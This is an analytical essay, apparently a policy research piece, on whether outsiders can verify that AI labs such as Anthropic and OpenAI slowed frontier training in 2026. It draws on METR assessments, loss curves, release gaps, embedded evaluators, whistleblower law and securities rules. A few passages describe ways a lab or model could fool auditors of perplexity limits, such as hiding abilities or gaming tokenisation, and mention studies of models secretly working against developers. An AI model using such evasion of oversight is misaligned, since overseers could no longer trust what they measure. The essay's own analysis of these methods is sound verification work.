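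Outsiders could have seen very little of this beforehand. Amodei had published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, but Anthropic had not announced the training run it planned for November. It was releasing models quickly, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its October prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, suggested that it did not intend to slow down alone. An outsider who based a prediction on that document would have been proved wrong within weeks.

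In 2022 Anthropic kept its unreleased chatbot secret, but in 2026 it had a reason to publicise the delay. Amodei wants Anthropic to adopt responsible practices that its competitors then copy, and they had to know about the delay to copy it. Publicity also had drawbacks. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of its investors had already wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

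### Could it have been a normal gap?

Within hours of the announcement, a commenter called Archimedes asked on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, whether there was any way to know the delay was real. The comment appears under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

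This is a good objection, because a lab doesn't have to start a new pretraining run as soon as the last one ends. It also has to train the resulting model to follow instructions and use tools. If no run was due in November, Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, which fits this explanation but doesn't show when it last finished pretraining.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside would reveal it. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker if Anthropic only described a loose schedule generously, because employees could honestly disagree about whether November had ever been a firm date.

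The staff transfers are better evidence. If Anthropic was just moving on to the later stages of training, it would have needed its reinforcement learning specialists more than usual, yet it reassigned some of them. Pretraining researchers may have less urgent work between runs, which would make them easier to lend to another team. Knowing how many of the hundred came from each team would therefore help.

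A third possible explanation is a shortage of chips. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment, which leaves room for other reasons. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term computing that autumn, so it may not have had enough chips free in November. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing Anthropic's choices more generally in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarks that the company is sometimes forced into them in ways that are not obvious.

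Four kinds of evidence would help to answer Archimedes.

| Evidence | If it was a normal gap | If Anthropic delayed the run |
|---|---|---|
| A training plan written before the decision | The run starts in January | The run starts in November |
| What was ready in November | Data, code or chips were missing | Only the security and alignment work was unfinished |
| The chips meant for the run | They did work planned months earlier | Managers had to find other uses for them |
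| Earlier gaps between pretraining runs | About as long as this one | Clearly shorter |

A plan dated before the announcement would be the most useful evidence, because Anthropic could not have written it to fit the announcement. If both explanations were partly true, the plan would also show how much each accounted for. For example, if it allowed four weeks between runs and the actual gap was ten, six of those weeks were a delay. An embedded evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, could check the plan without publishing it. Loss curves, which record a model's errors during training, could help date earlier runs.

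Anthropic could have made the question easier to answer by publishing the November date in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" in comments to Nolan about the summer's pauses.

### How much a six-week delay changes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*).

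The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay, which largely explains how 42 days can shrink to 2 or 3. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than a November run would have. The lab loses little by starting one run late if progress depends mostly on finding such methods, but it loses more if progress depends mostly on what researchers can learn only from large runs.

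Amodei wrote that the continuing research would recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", while Lifland's forecast implies that the lab recovers more than 90% of the lost time. Amodei was probably thinking of when Anthropic's next model would be ready, whereas Lifland was estimating when AI would become dangerous. A model could come out a month late and barely change when AI becomes dangerous, so the two claims don't necessarily conflict.

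The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, if Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. They estimate that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait would recur with every new frontier model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland stresses that the group's estimates for waiting periods are highly uncertain.

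Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may be substantial in the competition between them even if it does little to postpone dangerous AI. The forecast means that outsiders could find almost no sign of this slowdown in what AI can do.

### Looking for a stop in test results

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

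Suppose a lab on that trend stopped all capability work for six weeks, which is far more than Anthropic did. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, or 0.38 of a doubling time, and 2 to the power of 0.38 is 1.3. The time horizon of the lab's next model would therefore be shorter by a factor of 1.3, for example 20 hours instead of 26.

METR's published estimates are too uncertain to show a difference of that size. In 2025, it estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the range is about 4 times the bottom for GPT-5 and 11 times for Opus 4.5.

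The top of the GPT-5 range is also 1.9 times the central estimate. With errors of that size, a lab would have to stop completely for about three and a half months before its expected result fell outside the range around its actual result.

Testing more models would help if the lab never made up the lost time and each later model was also six weeks behind. If the measurement errors were independent and as large as the one for GPT-5, an analyst would need to test about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the stop at the 5% significance level. Comparing the lab with a rival on the same tasks could reduce this number, since some errors would affect both labs' models equally. But either way, the analyst would have to know how good the lab's models would have been without the stop, and labs don't all improve at the same steady rate.

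Lifland's group estimates a far smaller delay, of two and a half days. That is about 2% of a doubling time and would shorten a 26-hour time horizon by roughly 25 minutes.

### Looking for a stop in release dates

Release dates have an advantage over test scores because outsiders know the dates exactly, but the gaps between releases vary for many reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gaps between a lab's releases are normally distributed, with a mean of 8 weeks and a standard deviation of 4. A six-week stop would lengthen an average gap to 14 weeks, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Without any stop, a gap at least that long would occur about 7% of the time, so an analyst might find it suspicious.

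But the analyst will usually watch more than one gap. Over six gaps, which take a little under a year, the chance that all are shorter than 14 weeks is 0.933⁶, or 66%, so there is a 34% chance that at least one is longer. Across five such labs over the same period, the chance of at least one gap that long is 87%.

It therefore matters a lot whether the analyst picks the gap in advance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab stopped for six weeks, and that a stop adds six weeks to the gap it falls in.

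| How the analyst chooses the gap | Chance of a 14-week gap without a stop | Chance with a stop | Probability of a stop after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one gap in advance | 7% | 50% | 45% |
| Looks through six gaps for a long one | 34% | 65% | 17% |

Even the first method misses half of all six-week stops, because a stop may fall in a gap that would otherwise have been shorter than average. And a long gap is evidence only that something took longer. A failed training run that delayed the lab by six weeks would look the same as a deliberate six-week stop.

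The normal distribution is a simplification, since it makes about 2% of gaps negative. Real gaps probably have a longer tail on the high side. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has such a tail and no negative values. It puts the chance of a 14-week gap at about 8%, and the chance of at least one in six gaps at about 38%.

Real releases show further problems. The table applies the normal distribution to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its range for Claude Fable 5.1 covers every possible date in September 2026.

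| Gap | Length | Chance of a gap at least this long | What happened during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 10.7 weeks | 25% | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 12 to 16 weeks | 2% to 16% | The government restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic paused some training |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 6 to 10 weeks | 32% to 72% | Anthropic released other models |

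OpenAI confirmed that it cancelled a model and paused training during the first gap, yet one gap in four would be at least as long by chance. Counting every release would have hidden the disruption, because OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between the two Astra models. Its average gap over those 75 days was under three weeks.

The longest gap includes Anthropic's unannounced summer pause, but this doesn't clearly show that the method works, because the government's June order had also kept Fable 5 off the market for several weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported. An analyst who noticed the gap would naturally have blamed the government, and may have been right. Officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so even two labs slowing down together could have been due to an outside constraint.

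These calculations also use a mean and standard deviation from an invented lab. Three gaps are too few to estimate either figure for a real lab, and by the time a lab has released enough models to provide a baseline, its methods and typical pace may have changed.

Anthropic's delayed pretraining run cannot affect release dates until the resulting model is due, some time after January 2027. The company has not said when it originally planned to release the model, so even if it comes out six weeks late, outsiders will have no date to compare it with.

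## What evaluators, staff and company filings can reveal

Outsiders could not have detected the slowdowns of 2026 from release dates or test scores, but people inside the labs knew about them. Outsiders can learn what insiders know when a lab gives an evaluator access or publishes its own measurements, when its staff speak without its permission, or when it has to justify what it told investors.

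### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to study whether Anthropic's research was speeding up and how much of any increase came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

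METR's main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks. The index assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the results, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access, so that a delayed release would not look like slow research.

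Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not hold for messier work.

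Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders could not easily have reached that conclusion.

Anthropic also looked slower in its public account than in its private one. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, it was less sure that the speedup was below two, and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

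Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main finding.

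### How small a slowdown METR could detect

Suppose Anthropic's true rate over the year would have been 1.9 times the old one, but it had stopped all capability work for six weeks. Its average for the year would have fallen by 6/52, to about 1.7 times the old rate, well inside METR's interval. Even an eleven-week stop would have lowered the average only to 1.5, the bottom of the interval.

An evaluator who came back a year later would have to compare two uncertain estimates. If both were as precise as METR's and their errors were independent, the rate would have to fall by about 47% for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. That is equivalent to stopping completely for about 24 weeks. METR's own assessment came after a summer in which Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, but it still found that the company had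 sped up.

A log of the start date of each training run and the chips it used could show a six-week gap directly, without anyone having to infer it from benchmark scores. METR saw data on training compute, so an evaluator with similar access who was looking for a pause might find one that the index would miss.

A more basic difficulty is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas restraint means doing less than it could have done. In the progress model from the opening section, if AI made research 2.5 times as productive while leaders cut the share of resources for capability work from 80% to 64%, progress would still double (2.5 × 0.64 ÷ 0.8 = 2). Progress would also double at a lab whose productivity doubled while the share stayed the same. METR's finding therefore rules out a slowdown below Anthropic's old pace, but Anthropic could still have been holding back a fifth of its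 capability effort.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have helped outsiders tell restraint from failure. This was the closest anyone had come to measuring the split directly. Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, and we don't know why.

### From pace to intent

METR asked how fast Anthropic was moving and what part AI played, and did not set out to discover whether its leaders were holding back. Even the causes of the speed-up are in dispute. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli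 uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

To double progress, AI has to multiply research labour by about 3.5 if computing stays the same, but only by 2 if computing also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up to under half. If evaluators with internal data cannot agree with their readers about why a lab sped up, similar disagreements are likely about why a lab slowed down.

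An evaluator trying to determine whether a lab held back on purpose would need dated plans and records of leaders' decisions more than measurements of pace. A forecast made before a training run shows what the lab believed it could do, and details of bottlenecks would show whether chips or data had limited it. Anthropic redacted both, among other things, but METR could still report that it had found no bottleneck holding back the company's progress. That finding makes a chip shortage a less likely explanation for any slowdown in Anthropic's research during those months.

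Interviews can help too, because many people at a lab of thousands must carry out a decision to slow down. But an employee may know only that a project lost its chips, not why. American intelligence had notes of officials discussing Iran's decision to halt its nuclear weapons work. An evaluator who hears only from engineers may get no evidence that direct.

### The loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published a measurement of pretraining loss that outsiders had never had. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, would be 2, meaning the model would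 be as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for models back to GPT-3.5. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

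The curve covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving.

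Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and described loss as an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values.

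Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, which suggests that the company had recently finished pretraining a new model. This fits the LessWrong commenter's suspicion that the announced delay was a normal gap between runs. It is only a hint, because pretraining may have ended well before or after the date on the chart.

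### What a flat curve would mean

Loss would flatten if leaders decided against larger training runs, but also if the runs failed, the lab couldn't get enough chips, or it moved its effort to reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. Text is also partly unpredictable, so every model's loss must eventually approach a floor, though nobody knows where it is.

OpenAI's curve has a flat stretch that anyone looking for restraint would have mistaken for deliberate restraint. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Kaplan's article.

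| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but capability rose by 22 points because of better reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. Measuring loss would not have revealed OpenAI's August pause either, because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning.

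Loss is more useful to someone who also knows how much computing each run used. Labs can predict fairly accurately from small experiments what loss a larger run should reach. If a model does as well as predicted for its size, the training worked, and the lab used less computing than it might have. If it does much worse, something probably went wrong. An evaluator with these predictions could therefore tell a technical failure from a smaller run, but not whether the lab chose a small run or couldn't afford a bigger one.

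Short delays are also hard to detect from the curve. At the recent pace, a model that arrives six weeks late will be about 0.018 above the trend line. The steeper part of OpenAI's line is based on the few models since February 2026, and outsiders don't know how far models normally deviate from the trend.

Labs can also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as the test text includes such a token. An auditor would catch this at once, but a lab could also change how it divides text into tokens, train the model to predict several tokens together, or add data that makes its predictions look worse. Larsen and colleagues think auditors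 would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the lab had hidden.

These tricks help a lab pretend to be holding back. A lab that wanted to hide its restraint would instead train on text that resembles the test. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of progress.

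Larsen and colleagues also warn that a lab under a limit would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could catch up very fast once the limit was lifted. To an outsider, such a quick recovery would also be a sign of restraint.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down that begins with outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised them continuing access like an employee's and called this the key to verifying any commitment about pace. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

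Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it may not redact a finding just because it dislikes it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an earlier, stricter agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing in the review.

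OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so none is designed to find out whether OpenAI has slowed down.

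If somebody did try, one of Apollo's terms would matter a great deal: it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An engineer's account of why a project stopped might be the best evidence of intent inside the company, but it is also the kind of evidence OpenAI can most easily keep Apollo from publishing.

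Evaluators may eventually be able to compare labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Is METR independent enough?

Critics doubt that evaluators will stay impartial once they share an office with the people they assess. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also objects that Anthropic kept the right to redact in its first proposal, and says a company doing this has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

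METR has some ties to the companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for this work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The best evidence that METR does more than try to keep its host happy is what it has published about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had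 plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

The complaint about authority still stands, because a bank's supervisors can demand its records by law, while METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show. Anthropic could refuse requests, and it dropped the check on how it divided its computing. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. A subpoena would cover documents that an invited evaluator can't demand, but a lab that is quietly doing less seldom gives Congress a reason to issue one.

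Chiodo also raises a practical objection, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. By that standard, METR's interviews were a better start than its critics acknowledge, though fifteen is few for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Should the evidence be public?

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks verification is the wrong goal for now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

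Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's methods, which they can rarely discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from speed, could join the debate. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by inviting a friendly one.

The third is the most important for detecting restraint. If METR reported that a lab had deliberately slowed down, but redactions like Anthropic's hid the forecasts and budgets, a sceptic could not tell whether METR had checked the lab's account carefully or just accepted it. Disclosure is difficult because details of how a lab trains its models may help its rivals go faster, and Anthropic treats information about computing as commercially sensitive. But some figures reveal little about training methods. For example, a lab could let its evaluator publish the share of computing that went to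 capability work each quarter, rounded to the nearest tenth.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Reporters learned from insiders about Meta's disappointing Behemoth model, and leaked text revealed Mythos before Anthropic announced it. Whether a hidden slowdown would leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one talks that year is 63% if 100 people know, but 5% if only five do. A lab will struggle to hide moving a hundred engineers out of pretraining, but a chief executive who decides never to start a line of research may have to tell almost nobody.

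Labs can discourage people from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain any important change to it within 30 days, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices idle chips, would have to rely on more general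 laws.

SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for revealing a secret slowdown, because a slowdown is neither a danger nor a breach. The Act is more useful against false claims of restraint. It forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith. A lab that falsely told the public it had paused dangerous training could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and a safety employee could report it.

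SB 53 also covers only frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations, and many took far fewer. A company that has trained a model above the threshold must still publish its plan, but some of its most capable models may be exempt from the duties that apply to each release.

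### Silence and half-truths

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made securities law relevant as well. Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled on a company's liability for saying nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, and the company did not discuss how this could affect its storage business. Its shares fell by about 41% when it announced in February 2018 that it had lost storage contracts. Moab Partners, an investor, argued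 that a regulation called Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the known threat.

The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even when another rule required disclosure. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, whereas not mentioning it at all would be a pure omission.

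For a lab that slows down in secret, a great deal therefore depends on what it tells investors.

| What the lab says after its leaders cut capability work | Likely position under Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the pace of its research | A pure omission, so investors have no claim |
| "We aim to lead the field" | Probably too vague to support a claim |
| "We may one day have to slow our research" | Possibly a half-truth, because the slowdown has already happened |
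| "We have put all our new chips into training larger models" | False, and fraudulent if it is material and the leaders knew |

Earlier cases give the third row some support. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Google's parent company over filings that described a risk as hypothetical after it had allegedly come true. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying the company did not intend to slow down alone. If its leaders meant that at the time, changing their minds in November did not make the statement false. The statement might have been misleading if they had already decided to delay the next training run, though a six-week delay may be too small to count as material.

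Leaving facts out of a prospectus is also riskier than leaving them out of an ordinary statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a registration statement that omits a fact the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Court pointed to that difference in *Macquarie*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can also enforce its disclosure rules itself, so a company can break the law by staying silent even when private investors cannot sue over it.

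Employees can therefore lawfully report a lab that tells investors it is racing while it is slowing down. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when its penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer who knew that the chips had gone elsewhere would have legal protection and a financial incentive to come forward. If the lab had told investors nothing about its pace, the engineer might not have that protection or incentive.

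Lawsuits could bring out internal records, as one did with Enron's recorded calls, but usually not soon. Federal law generally stops investors from demanding a company's documents until a judge has found their complaint specific enough to proceed. To get that far, they need some inside evidence, often from former employees. Investors also seldom sue before the share price has fallen, so a slowdown that never hurt the shares could stay hidden even if the company kept every record of it.
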